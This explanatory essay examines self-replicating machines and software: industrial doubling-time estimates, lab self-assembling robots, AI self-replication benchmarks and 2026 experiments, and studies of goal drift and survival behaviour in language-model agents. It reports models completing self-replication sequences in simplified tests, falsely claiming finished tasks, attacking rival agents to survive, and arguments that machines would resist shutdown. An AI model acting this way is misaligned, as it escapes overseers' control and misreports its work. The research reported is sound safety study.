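Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) uses existing factories, instead of a detailed design, to estimate how fast robots could multiply once AI could control them as well as people control their own bodies. Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, calls the work a rough research note. It assumes today's physical technology and plentiful AI to do the thinking. Forethought expects whole arrays of factory machines to replicate collectively. Many of these machines might be humanoid at first, because most existing equipment is designed for human workers, but Forethought expects more specialised designs to replace them.

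One of Forethought's two calculations compares the value that manufacturing adds in a year with the value of its physical capital. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of buildings, machines and other physical capital. (Forethought gives both figures in billions, which must be a mistake, since the American economy produced more than $25 trillion that year. The ratio is unaffected.) If all the added value consisted of new factories and equipment, manufacturing could replace its entire physical capital in about 2.1 years (5.4/2.6).

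Forethought then adjusts the calculation. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which it regards as a small problem. The calculation also leaves out human labour, very roughly half the cost, but Forethought expects round-the-clock operation to more than offset this. Finally, it expects AI management to raise productivity two- to fourfold, which brings the doubling time down to a year or less.

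The result depends heavily on the last correction, for which there is little direct evidence. The calculation also leaves out wear, and it treats growth as a single round of construction, although new factories could start producing before the round was over. If they did, the formula for continuous growth would give a doubling time of 1.4 years before any of Forethought's corrections, or 1.8 years with wear of 10% a year. More seriously, the figures cover only manufacturing. Independent machines would also need mines, power stations and transport, and if these produce less per dollar of capital than factories, the whole system would grow more slowly.

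The other calculation estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot would work three times as many hours and be twice as productive per hour, so its work would be worth six times as much, or $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.

Forethought thinks this is too fast, because the price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. If a company normally spreads the cost of a factory over ten years, but the robots have to build a new one every year, the factory cost per robot rises tenfold. With a two-year doubling time, it rises only fivefold. Forethought says the robots' output could then cover this cost, because they would produce six times as much in two years as in five months, though the correct figure is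 4.8. Building factories in weeks would also be very expensive, if possible at all. These corrections raise the estimate to one or two years. Forethought then halves it, assuming that AI would save the half of construction costs that might now go on human mental work. This again gives about a year or less, but Forethought has less confidence in this method.

Both estimates assume that AI would make production much more efficient, so they are not entirely independent. Forethought concludes in its main text that the first doubling would take about a year, but gives "a few years" in its appendix. Either would be faster than the most recent doubling in the number of robots worldwide, which took six years.

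Forethought also expects growth to speed up, because industries usually cut their costs as they gain experience. It estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take six months each, and the three after that three months each. After just over five years there would be 512 times as many robots, doubling about every six weeks. Rats can multiply about that fast in good conditions, which Forethought takes as evidence that complicated replicators could too.

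Extending such trends much further is risky. Forethought estimates that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots. If costs kept falling until there were that many, the doubling time would be a few hours on its middle estimate and less than a second on its most aggressive one. No factory could work that fast, so the trend would have to end before then. Forethought warns that factories or other equipment might improve more slowly than robots and slow down the whole system.

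### The work left for people

The need for human labour could also limit how fast robots multiply. Holden Karnofsky argues in a series of essays that AI could make science and technology advance explosively, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he concedes that automating almost everything could be very different from automating everything. If AI could do only 99% of the necessary work, he writes, the remaining 1% might slow everything down.

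Suppose each new machine takes 1,000 hours of work, done one task after another, and people do 50 of those hours (5%) while machines do the rest. If the machines become ten times as fast, the total falls to 145 hours, so copying is about seven times as fast. Even if the machines became infinitely fast, the 50 human hours would remain, so speeding up the machines can't make copying more than 20 times as fast. Having several people work on each new machine at once would shorten the time further, but it would still take 50 hours of human labour.

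The number of workers needed is a bigger problem, because the hours of human work double whenever the fleet does. The table starts with 1,000 machines and doubles them every year, with each person working 2,000 hours a year. It also shows what happens if each machine needs less human work as experience grows.

| Year | New machines | Workers at 50 hours per machine | Workers if hours per machine fall 20% a year | Workers if hours per machine halve each year |
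|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 11 | 1 million | 26,000 | 2,700 | 25 |
| 21 | 1 billion | 26 million | 300,000 | 25 |

So even with steady progress in automation, the workforce will keep growing unless the hours per machine fall at least as fast as the number of machines rises. The table includes only the work of building machines, and people might also have to help with repairs.

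In Feynman's plan, an Autofac that couldn't solve a problem would ask a person, and the answer would go to all the other Autofacs so that nobody had to answer the same question twice. He recognises that the plan would fail if new kinds of problems kept appearing as fast as new Autofacs. He expects such problems to become rarer, but calls this "a hope and only a hope".

A reader who had worked for a metal parts manufacturer was less optimistic. The company had spent more than a decade trying to fully automate production. Its machines often ran for six hours or more without help, but people still changed the cutting tools once or twice a shift and then spent up to an hour adjusting the settings. Sometimes they had to clear tangled metal shavings every 15 minutes. Feynman thinks a pair of robot arms could do all these tasks. The reader estimated that a system that could make almost any metal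 part would take excellent engineers 100 to 1,000 working years to develop, and that it would still lack chips, plastics, lubricants and much else.

The company was nevertheless making a lot of money, because its partly automated machines were more productive than manual ones. Such owners may have little reason to pay for the last few per cent of automation while workers are available. If production grew rapidly, they would eventually run out of workers and have a reason to automate the rest.

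Karnofsky answers his own objection by saying that AI wouldn't have to automate the whole economy. It might be enough to automate the development of computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, which could then supply one another with energy, materials and computing power. He admits that he hasn't shown in detail how to do this without leaving some work for people. A shorter list of products would remove many human jobs, just as using 18 elements instead of 84 made it easier for the NASA factory to be self-sufficient. But many of the remaining jobs would be irregular, such as clearing a jam or assembling a machine that nobody had built before. Single-purpose devices are worst at these, so even a population almost entirely of specialised machines would probably need some general-purpose robots.

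## Laboratory experiments on machines that build and copy machines

Nobody has built any of these factories, but researchers have built small machines that assemble copies of themselves. The important details of each experiment are what the machine copied, what parts it started from, how much people helped, and whether the copy could make another copy.

### Early experiments

In 1957 the geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger described a set of wooden blocks with hooks. Shaking a tray of loose blocks did not join them, but if the tray already held two blocks hooked together in a certain way, shaking made other pairs link in the same way, and those pairs could cause more to form. The blocks replicated, though each copy had only two parts and the person shaking the tray supplied all the energy.

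In 2000, Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack used simulated evolution to design crawling robots, and a 3D printer made the bodies. People only had to fit the motors. The robots couldn't build anything, and the printer didn't make other printers.

A robot at Johns Hopkins University assembled a copy of itself in 2003 from a few prepared modules. In 2005, Lipson's group at Cornell built a tower of four cubes, each with its own motor, magnets and processor. The tower bent over, picked up more cubes and stacked them into a second tower in about two and a half minutes. Both copies had the same design as the originals, so in principle they could build further copies, as long as people kept supplying modules in the right places.

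The RepRap project, which Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005, developed a desktop 3D printer that can make many of the plastic parts for a copy of itself. People buy the motors, electronics and metal rods and assemble the new printer by hand.

In 2015 researchers at Cambridge reported on a robot arm that glued small cubes, some with motors inside, into simple crawlers. The arm measured how far each crawler moved and based the next batch on the best designs, and the designs improved over ten generations. The researchers called the arm a "mother robot", but the crawlers couldn't build anything, and the arm itself stayed the same throughout.

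### Robots that take in parts from other robots

Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Metabolism*, describe robots that grow by absorbing parts from their surroundings or from other robots. The team, mostly from Columbia University, sets two conditions for calling this a metabolism. A robot may get physical help only from other robots made of the same components, and it may take in only energy and ready-made robots or robot parts.

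The component is a Truss Link, a motorised bar that weighs 280 grams and can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres. A magnet at each end swivels to grip other links from a wide range of angles. One link can only crawl forwards and backwards. Three links in a triangle can steer round obstacles, and six in a tetrahedron (a pyramid with four triangular faces) can topple over on to them. Both sides of the argument about specialised machines accept that joining these very limited machines adds abilities.

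In the main experiment, six loose links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star. The triangle absorbed the star, and the resulting flat shape crawled off a ledge, leaned against a cylinder and folded itself into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which helped it move about two-thirds faster down a gentle slope.

A person drove the links in every physical experiment, using a keyboard and some pre-programmed movements. The researchers also had to design the course around the robot. Folding the flat shape was so difficult that they made 37 attempts while they adjusted the course and the operator learned the controls. They first succeeded on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment.

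Wyder and colleagues also simulated 2,000 runs in which the links moved at random for 20 minutes. The flat shape formed in 44% of the runs, but a tetrahedron never did. Because an operator had managed to make one, they conclude that more runs would eventually have produced a tetrahedron by chance, and that links could therefore "grow" without guidance. They may be right, but it could take a long time. If each run had a 0.15% chance of producing a tetrahedron, the average wait would be more than nine days, and 2,000 runs would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one. Since none appeared, the real wait is probably longer.

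The simulation predicted the robots' movement poorly. The triangle crawled about six times as far per cycle in simulation as on real carpet, mostly because of differences in friction. This is a bad sign for schemes like AutoFac, in which a factory would test robot designs in simulation before building them.

Other experiments tested repair. When robots fell off a 30-centimetre ledge and came apart, the operator could sometimes put them back together, but in several attempts links rolled away or the operator gave up. In another experiment, a tetrahedron latched on to a spare link, dropped its walking stick as if the stick's battery had died, and picked up the spare. A link automatically shrinks and lets go when its battery runs low. This requires working motors, so a link with a jammed motor would presumably stay attached, and the robot might be unable to remove it.

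One experiment came close to reproduction. A tetrahedron with a walking stick stood on a raised platform, lowered the stick through a slot and lifted the joint between a triangle and a star below. The loose ends of the star then shuffled into place, forming a new tetrahedron that crawled away after about ten minutes. The researchers needed 61 trials to work out the set-up. After their last change, three of ten attempts succeeded.

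The new robot had six links and its helper had seven, so the new robot would have had to pick up a seventh link as a walking stick before it could help in the same way. The researchers had shown a tetrahedron doing that in the main experiment, but they didn't show a robot made with help then helping to make another.

Wyder and colleagues think robots will have to look after their own bodies because their numbers will grow beyond what human engineers can maintain. They acknowledge that even a self-sustaining population would need a continued supply of robot material. The materials in each link cost more than $200 and include motors and electronics that links cannot make in any arrangement.

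### A robot that assembles another robot

A robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has built another complete robot of its own kind. Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld presented the machine in 2024 in *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*. It is an arm with a gripper at each end, so it can walk across the structure it is building.

The robot is meant for construction. A single robot wastes a lot of time carrying each block across a large structure, and it might finish sooner if it first built more robots. Gershenfeld's group had already simulated this. MIT News reported in 2022 that the group had worked on when to build more robots and how big to make them, but Gershenfeld said a fully autonomous system was still years away. The magnetic joints of the earlier robots were also too weak for one robot to build another.

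The newer robot has eight modules: two grippers, two wrists and four elbows. Each is a motor attached to a frame of circuit boards and is of little use alone. A person puts a module in a fixed place, and the robot picks it up and stacks it on the previous one. Small heaters then solder the two modules together, which takes about six minutes. People also wire up the power.

After a while, the builder can't reach the top of the new robot. The unfinished robot then helps to complete its own assembly, either by bending down to connect to the next module itself or by moving within the builder's reach.

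The two robots then built a small beam that could hold one robot's weight. One robot fetched aluminium blocks and passed them to the other, which put them in place. This was hardly faster than using one robot, because the job was so small. Smith and colleagues didn't have the second robot build a third, but it has the same design as the first, so it could presumably build one with the same human help.

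Reliability would be a problem on a larger job. A central computer plans every movement in advance, and the robot can't tell when a step has gone wrong. In a test of walking back and forth along a beam, the failure rate was 7.1%. If that rate applies to each step and failures are independent, a robot has about a 48% chance of taking ten steps without a mistake.

### Why the machines start from complicated parts

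The robots in these experiments all start from parts far more complicated than ore or sheet metal. Even the RepRap, which makes its plastic parts from simple filament, needs ready-made motors and electronics.

One reason is that errors add up. If a robot has to join eight modules and succeeds with each one 95% of the time, it will complete about two-thirds of its copies. If it had to join 1,000 smaller parts, it would need to succeed with each one 99.96% of the time to do as well. Ready-made modules avoid this because a factory has already done most of the assembly and can discard any faulty modules.

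Modules can also compensate for a robot's imprecise movements. The magnets on the Columbia links swivel into line, and the MIT modules have magnets and raised features that guide them into place. A robot that wound its own motor coils or etched its own circuits would have to be far more precise.

Making a part also takes different equipment from fitting it. Smith and colleagues could buy aluminium faces for their building blocks for less than 30 cents each, because a circuit board manufacturer already had the equipment to make them. A robot making these faces itself would need a copy of that equipment, which has parts of its own. The NASA group's list of parts grew in the same way.

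The RepRap printer makes parts but can't assemble them, while the MIT robot assembles parts that have to be supplied. A system combining the two would still need imported motors and chips, which probably account for most of the human effort that goes into making the machine.

These are the kind of over-capable parts that von Neumann warned against, so the experiments explain very little about how machines could reproduce from raw materials. They are better evidence about assembly, and suggest that a robot doesn't need human-like hands or much intelligence to build a copy of itself from parts designed for the purpose.

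### Programs that copy themselves

Programs avoid most of these difficulties because a computer can copy any file. But to copy itself without help, an AI system also has to obtain its own files, find computers that can run them and keep the copies running.

*RepliBench*, published in 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems, tests the abilities an AI model would need to copy itself. It divides replication into four parts: obtaining the files that make up the model, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on another computer, and keeping that copy running out of human control. The models attempted 20 groups of tasks in closed environments with simulated services wherever possible.

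The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, and on 9 when it faced only the hardest versions. However, a task counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds on just 7% of attempts has a better than even chance of doing that, so a score above 50% doesn't mean the model is reliable.

The models tested in *RepliBench* were good at dealing with companies that rent out computers, but they failed completely at a simulated identity check and struggled to set up copies that would keep running. They did badly in the area that included tests of whether a copy could make a further copy. *RepliBench* concluded that they were not yet a credible threat but were improving rapidly.

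Some results may understate what the models could do. A few models refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, and others claimed to have finished a task when they had done nothing.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later compared models over time on 11 of the 20 groups. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected and remained weakest at the later steps. A model with a 60% chance of completing each of four steps would complete all four only 13% of the time.

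The UK AI Security Institute notes that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could copy itself in practice or that it would try. The institute also had no evidence of models trying to replicate unprompted.

That judgement covers models released up to October 2025. A year later, the AI company Anthropic published experiments that tested the whole process. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, small models could do the individual steps but struggled to complete the full sequence. The more capable GLM-5.2 and models stronger than it completed the sequence in simplified tests that left out some security measures.

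The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* describes a test in which a small Google model ran on 15 cheap television boxes and replicated across a simplified network. This seems to conflict with the finding that small models struggled, though the two reports may describe tests that were simplified to different degrees.

Anthropic predicted that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Some experts replied that the models were too large to move around efficiently and wouldn't find enough computing power to run independently. Others accused the company of exaggerating, or took the warning as a hypothetical rather than a prediction.

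The experiments go further than RepliBench because some models completed the whole sequence. But they did so on test networks with some obstacles removed, so the results are weak evidence about real networks. The forecast depends on a past trend continuing, and on what succeeds in simplified tests also working on computers whose owners are trying to protect them.

### An agent that rebuilds itself from a description

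*Dalek* (Xie, 2026) applies von Neumann's scheme to an AI agent. The constructor, copier and controller are programs, and the description is a text containing their code. A language model writes new programs, and a compiler tests them. The host computer only runs programs, stores files and sends messages. Each agent also keeps a log of what has happened to it. Its offspring inherit the description but start with an empty log.

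In one experiment, Xie asked a Dalek to write "hello" in a file and read it back. The Dalek had no program for handling files, so the language model wrote one. Two versions failed their tests and the third passed. The Dalek then installed the program and used it to finish the task. The whole process took about 90 seconds. The Dalek's offspring inherited an exact copy of the program.

In an earlier attempt, the language model had written a program that could only write that one message, and then never used it. Xie changed the model's instructions to ask for general parts that the Dalek could reuse. Unlike the earlier program, one that could read and write any file would be useful for later generations to inherit.

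Another experiment tested whether a Dalek could recover the ability to reproduce. Xie removed the controller, and a request for offspring then had no effect. The language model received a specification of what the controller had to do, but not the old code, and wrote a different program that met it. With this new controller, the Dalek produced a child and the child produced a grandchild, both carrying the same new controller. The run took four minutes.

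In a third experiment, exact copying spread a mistake. Xie had three Daleks, each of which was supposed to restart any neighbour that stopped. When Xie shut one down, its neighbour detected the failure but didn't restart the stopped Dalek. The language model had put one command in the wrong format when it wrote the rescue program, and both offspring of the original Dalek had inherited the error. After a diagnosis from outside, the model wrote a corrected program in about 70 seconds, and the neighbour then restarted the missing Dalek. The fabricators' faulty gauge would spread in the same way.

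Some damage to a Dalek can't be repaired. All changes to a Dalek go through one program, and if that program is lost without a successor, there is no way to install a new one. A message that crashes a Dalek can also crash it again after every restart, including restarts by a neighbour, because the Dalek goes back to the message it hadn't finished.

Xie cautions that the experiments using a real language model were single runs, so they show that these things can happen but not how often. People also decided what each Dalek should do, what needed repair and whether the result was good enough, so a Dalek has some autonomy in how it acts but none in setting its goals.

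A Dalek also has an important imported part, a language model that runs on a remote service and only exchanges messages with it. The description that the parent passed on in the controller experiment was about 48,000 characters long, roughly the length of a long magazine article, and didn't include the model. Ordinary programs do the copying, so if the service closed down, Daleks could keep copying themselves but couldn't write new programs. The miners and fabricators had the same weakness.

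### Copying programs and copying machines

The table compares the results for machines and programs.

| Experiment | What was built or copied | Starting parts | Human help | Could the copy make another? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose blocks, 1957 | A pair of hooked blocks | Loose wooden blocks | Shaking the tray | Yes |
| Lipson and Pollack, 2000 | Crawling robots | Printing material and ready-made motors | Fitting the motors | No |
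| Johns Hopkins, 2003 | A whole robot | A few prepared modules | Making and laying out the modules | In principle |
| Cornell cubes, 2005 | A tower of four cubes | Motorised cubes | Making and supplying the cubes | In principle |
| RepRap, from 2005 | Many of a printer's plastic parts | Plastic filament | Buying the other parts and assembling the printer | Yes, with the same help |
| Cambridge "mother robot", 2015 | Small crawlers | Cubes, some with motors | Making the cubes and the arm | No |
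| Wyder and colleagues | A six-link tetrahedron | Truss Links | Making the links and controlling every run | Not shown |
| Smith and colleagues | A whole robot | Eight finished modules | Supplying modules and wiring the power | Not shown |
| RepliBench, 2025 | Separate steps in copying an AI model | Model files and simulated services | Setting the tasks | Tested separately; models struggled |
| Anthropic, 2026 | An AI model | Model files and a network of devices | Setting up a simplified network | Reported in simplified tests |
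| Dalek, 2026 | An agent's programs and description | Text, a computer and a remote language model | Setting tasks and diagnosing faults | Yes, to a third generation |

Copying a program requires only existing computers, whereas copying a machine requires an industry. A model with 26 billion parameters, about the size of the one on the television boxes, takes up 13 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. An internet connection of 100 megabits a second can transfer that in about 17 minutes. Feynman estimated that his Autofac would take five weeks to copy itself.

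Programs still depend on the same industry for the computers they run on. Suppose a program doubles every hour, runs one copy per computer, and has access to a million computers. It will fill them all in 20 hours, and after that it can spread only as fast as people build more. The miners and fabricators reached the same limit when they had to import their controllers, but a program has to import all of its hardware.

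If people disappeared, the computers would gradually fail even if the power stayed on, and the copies would be lost. A self-copying program therefore fails the removal test, although it could be very hard to get rid of while people kept the computers running.

A robot civilisation would still benefit from how easily programs can be copied. Engineers would have to solve a control problem only once for each type of machine, and every later machine of that type could have the solution within minutes. This especially helps specialised machines. A population with 1,000 types of machine would need to make 1,000 types of body, but it could store and copy the 1,000 control programs very easily.

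## Where machines could get open-ended goals

In the laboratory experiments, people arranged for the machines and programs to copy themselves. A population that stored control programs for all its machines would still need something to make it continue working after it completed the last human order. An open-ended goal, such as keeping every warehouse full, could do this. People might assign such a goal, training might produce one by accident, or selection might favour machines that behave as if they had one.

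### Goals that people assign

It is easy to tell a machine to do something for ever, but harder to know whether it would then look after itself without being told to. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that it would, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the machine keeps running. In his view, a machine that plans well enough would protect itself, gather resources and resist changes to its goals unless its designers took care to prevent this. In 2012 Bostrom similarly argued that some instrumental goals, including survival, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources, help with nearly any final goal.

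A machine has much more reason to keep itself running if its goal has no end. Suppose a machine builds 100 robots a day, and each day has a 1% chance of ending in a breakdown that nobody will repair. The machine could halve this risk by stopping for a day to fit a spare part. If its job is to build 400 robots, fitting the part raises its chance of finishing from 97% to 98.5%, but adds a day to a four-day job. If its job is to build as many robots as it can, it loses a day's output of 100 robots, but the number it can expect to build before breaking down rises from 10,000 to 20,000 on average.

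In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a related result for a simplified decision problem. The machine's world has a limited number of states, each with a fixed reward. The machine always knows which state it is in, makes the best possible choices, and weighs distant rewards almost as heavily as immediate ones. Suppose it can either switch itself off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among nine others. If ten different rewards are assigned to these states at random, switching off is best one time in ten. More generally, if the options after one action include a copy of those after another, plus extra ones, the first action is at least as good for most ways of assigning rewards. Turner and colleagues measure a machine's power by how well it could do on average across many possible rewards, and conclude that the best choices tend to preserve that power.

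"Most" here means most of the possible ways to assign rewards to states, but people don't choose rewards at random. Someone who wants a furnace to stop on command could give the "off" state the highest reward. The proof also covers only perfect decision-makers, which real training rarely produces, although Turner and a co-author later extended the result to some imperfect ones.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow studied what a rational agent would do if its desires were random, and found less support for Bostrom's list. Such an agent would tend to preserve its desires, leave less to chance, and prefer choices that give it more choices later. Gallow found no similar tendency to improve itself or gather resources. The philosopher Christian Tarsney sees some truth in the claim that power helps with most goals, but doubts that it helps us predict much, because we often can't tell which options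 would give an agent more power without knowing what it wants.

Both philosophers examined the fear that almost any highly intelligent machine would seek power, whatever its goals. Their criticisms matter less for a robot civilisation whose goal we know. If that goal is to keep warehouses full, electricity, spare parts and continued operation help, even if they don't help with a goal picked at random.

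The reasoning applies only to a machine that can represent these things. Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot, which he thought might resist being switched off. An ordinary chess program wouldn't, because it represents only positions on a board and can't take a power cut into account. Likewise, a press whose job was to stamp bottle caps for ever would have an open-ended goal, but it couldn't work out that it needed oil.

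Designers could give the press a rule instead. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low, without reasoning about what would happen otherwise. But such rules cover only the needs designers foresaw. A machine with a broader view, such as Ngo's overseer, would have to handle the rest. If its goal were open-ended, it would have a reason to keep the presses oiled, and one such machine might look after thousands of them.

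### Goals that come from training

People would also want an assigned goal to last. Researchers have tested whether goals last in agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a series of actions.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In some runs, the instructions were to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, while news reports and messages from investors favoured profit. In others, the goal was profit, while the reports and messages favoured cutting emissions. No message ordered the agent to change its goal. On a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1 (complete drift), the agents scored between 0.25 and 0.37 when their goal was to reduce emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was profit. They drifted much less when the instructions emphasised that the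 assigned goal was their only one.

In a harder test, Arike and colleagues told the agents to pursue profit for a while as a step towards reducing emissions. They were looking for early signs of "intrinsification", in which a machine adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent one. For example, a machine that collects spare parts to keep its warehouses full might end up collecting them for their own sake.

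Three of the four models drifted substantially, and they drifted more after pursuing profit for longer. GPT-4o mini drifted after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought, even after 64 steps, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old shares. All the models were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

This drift looks more like habit than a new goal. Arike and colleagues replaced the agents' earlier actions with meaningless text, and the models that had drifted most also tended to do worst in this test, as if they were continuing whatever pattern they found. Filler of the same length had much less effect when it came in a single message. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, so the researchers call this evidence only suggestive. When they asked the agents to state their goals at the end of the hardest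 runs, GPT-4o mini usually gave the wrong one, which fits either explanation.

Newer models keep to their goals better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment test with seven newer models or versions of models and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Several carried on drifting, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. When the earlier run was longer and included a planned change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did so consistently. Other models usually invested new money correctly but kept the old shares.

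Menon and colleagues also changed an agent's instructions halfway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. An agent can therefore fail by keeping a goal too long as well as by dropping it too soon.

These results suggest that a new machine with perfect instructions could still pick up a wrong goal from the records of the machine it replaced, much as the fabricators in the earlier example could inherit a faulty gauge. But the effect depends on the setting, since most of the same models recovered well from another agent's mistakes in a simulated emergency department. In both settings, the agents had only two goals to choose between and worked for dozens of steps, whereas a robot civilisation would have to keep its goals for decades.

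Over such periods, it might be hard even to tell whether a goal had drifted. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, a 2026 review, finds no agreed way to distinguish drift from sensible adaptation in current agents. If a machine stops filling warehouses and repairs a power station instead, it may have drifted from its goal or be pursuing it intelligently.

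All these tests start with a goal that people assigned. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) comes closer to showing that training itself can supply goals. It tested three models with programming instructions that conflicted with values such as security and privacy. The agents readily broke instructions that went against these values, but resisted giving up the values. They broke more instructions over time, especially when the code contained repeated comments in favour of the value. So training had left them with preferences that could override an assigned goal. But these preferences concern how to do a job, and wouldn't give a machine a reason to start another job when it had finished.

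Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told six models that they had no task and could do what they wanted, and ran each model three times, for ten cycles per run. In seven of the 18 runs, the agent gave itself a project. One agent studied how ants find their way, invented an algorithm based on a scent that repels ants instead of attracting them, and wrote a program to test it, though it could not run the program. In four runs the agent experimented on its own thinking, and in the other seven it philosophised about its nature. Some models behaved the same way in all three runs.

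The agents had more direction than "do what you want" suggests. The prompt described each one as "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to choose what to explore, which is itself an open-ended goal. The surrounding software also restarted the agents after every cycle, so they didn't keep themselves going. Szeider thinks their behaviour probably reflects their training data and design. His results suggest that a language model can easily fill in the details of a vague assignment, but not that it would continue without one.

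In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) looked for a more basic goal, survival. Their agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid, where moving used energy and an agent died when it ran out. The prompt described the world and the possible actions, including reproduction, but gave no goal. The agents looked for energy anyway. In a test with plenty of energy, agents running on GPT-4o mini also reproduced, and their numbers grew exponentially.

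Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always did so when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when it led through deadly poison. The researchers conclude that training on large amounts of text gives models habits that favour survival. However, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went for the treasure, even through the poison.

In another test, two agents were about to run out of energy and there was none left to find. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the prompt called the situation a game. These percentages are consistent with just six trials for each model and prompt, so a few different choices would change them a lot. The effect of the word "game" also suggests that the model was continuing a familiar kind of story, though people behave differently in games too. The agents could also reproduce by choosing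 an action from a list, without needing a factory.

### Robots that learn for the sake of learning

Robots built for open-ended learning are designed to get their goals from training. A robot guided by its own improvement, for example, might compare how much better it has become at several skills. Suppose its success at turning a valve has risen from 20% to 45%, while it always succeeds at opening a hatch and never manages to lift a boulder. It will practise with the valve until it stops improving, then move on to something else. It will continue this way as long as its surroundings offer something new to learn.

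A robot of this kind might discover how to replace a worn bearing, but only because the skill was new to it. Once it had mastered the repair, the signal would not reward repeating it, even if the robot's own bearings were failing. The robot would therefore need another goal, besides learning, that made repairs worthwhile.

van Lier and colleagues regard such a high level of autonomy as remote from most practical robotics, because people usually build robots for a specific purpose. They do think the same methods could help working robots to cope with unfamiliar surroundings or vague instructions. The purpose would then limit where the robot worked, but its designers still couldn't predict everything it would learn.

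### Goals that selection favours

If machines copy themselves with variations, selection can give them a direction that nobody assigned. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray tested this in Tierra, a world inside a computer. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* (Rennard, 2004) explains that in Tierra, processor instructions stand in for matter, processor time for energy, and memory for space. Ray wrote one self-copying program of 80 instructions and let its copies mutate. He gave them no task, but when the memory filled up, the system deleted programs to make room.

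Shorter programs soon appeared, because they took less time to copy. Some were parasites of only 45 instructions, which had lost the ability to copy themselves and used the copying instructions of their neighbours. Programs that resisted the parasites then evolved. The parasites were specialists, but unlike the specialised machines in a factory, they did nothing for the programs they depended on.

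Ray had to write the first self-copying program himself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with random code instead. Their system repeatedly joined two programs, ran them as one, and separated them. Each program could overwrite the other, so one that happened to copy itself over its neighbour would spread. In 1,000 runs with the programming language Forth, self-copying programs appeared quickly. On a two-dimensional grid, one type took over the whole space and later split into varieties.

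Copying was unusually easy in these experiments. In Forth, a single byte could copy itself, and longer self-copying programs developed from it. In another language, where copying was more complicated, self-copying programs appeared more slowly and less reliably. Self-copying robots wouldn't appear by chance, but once people had built the first one, copying errors could produce variation for selection to act on.

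Nothing in these programs represents a goal. They spread because programs that copied themselves replaced those that didn't. Copying is their aim only in the sense that low prices are the aim of a competitive market. This process favours useful work only if the work helps the programs copy themselves.

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) added a reward for useful work by giving programs that solved mathematical problems more chances to interact with others. Over a million rounds, both copying and problem-solving consistently emerged from random code. Other programs soon overwrote any program that solved problems but couldn't copy itself. The system never copied programs itself, but people had chosen the problems and the reward. Without the reward, programs that solved problems would have had no advantage, and mutations would probably have destroyed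 the ability.

A robot population might lose its assigned goal in the same way. Suppose self-copying robots spend part of their time filling warehouses. In a population of a million, a copying error makes one robot ignore this job, which lets it and its descendants make 10% more copies than the others in each generation. After about 145 generations, those descendants would outnumber the robots that still did the job.

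### Borrowed goals and goals of one's own

Van Hateren (2015) argues in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized* that reproduction is what makes a machine's goals its own. In his theory, a living thing has a rough internal estimate, spread throughout its body, of how well it is doing at reproducing. The organism varies its behaviour little when the estimate is high and more when it is low, which gives it a chance of finding something better. Natural selection keeps the estimate fairly accurate, so raising it becomes the organism's ultimate goal, and all its other goals serve this one.

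A living thing can therefore give up a goal that no longer serves it. A robot that engineers breed for speed can't decide that speed has stopped being useful, because the engineers decide which robots reproduce. Van Hateren writes that the goals of such robots remain "parasitic on human goals".

He considers giving self-reproducing machines a different ultimate goal, such as speed. But the part of a machine that represents this goal could change like any other part, and selection would favour changes that led to more reproduction. He expects the goal to turn into reproduction eventually, and sooner in intelligent machines, which constantly have to change their lesser goals. Keeping the goal separate from everything that learns or evolves might prevent this, but he doesn't know whether that is possible.

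His theory has worked in his own simulations of evolution, but nobody has built a machine based on it. He advises against trying, because the machines could multiply like a plague and compete with people for resources. He leaves open whether a machine could have goals of its own in some other way.

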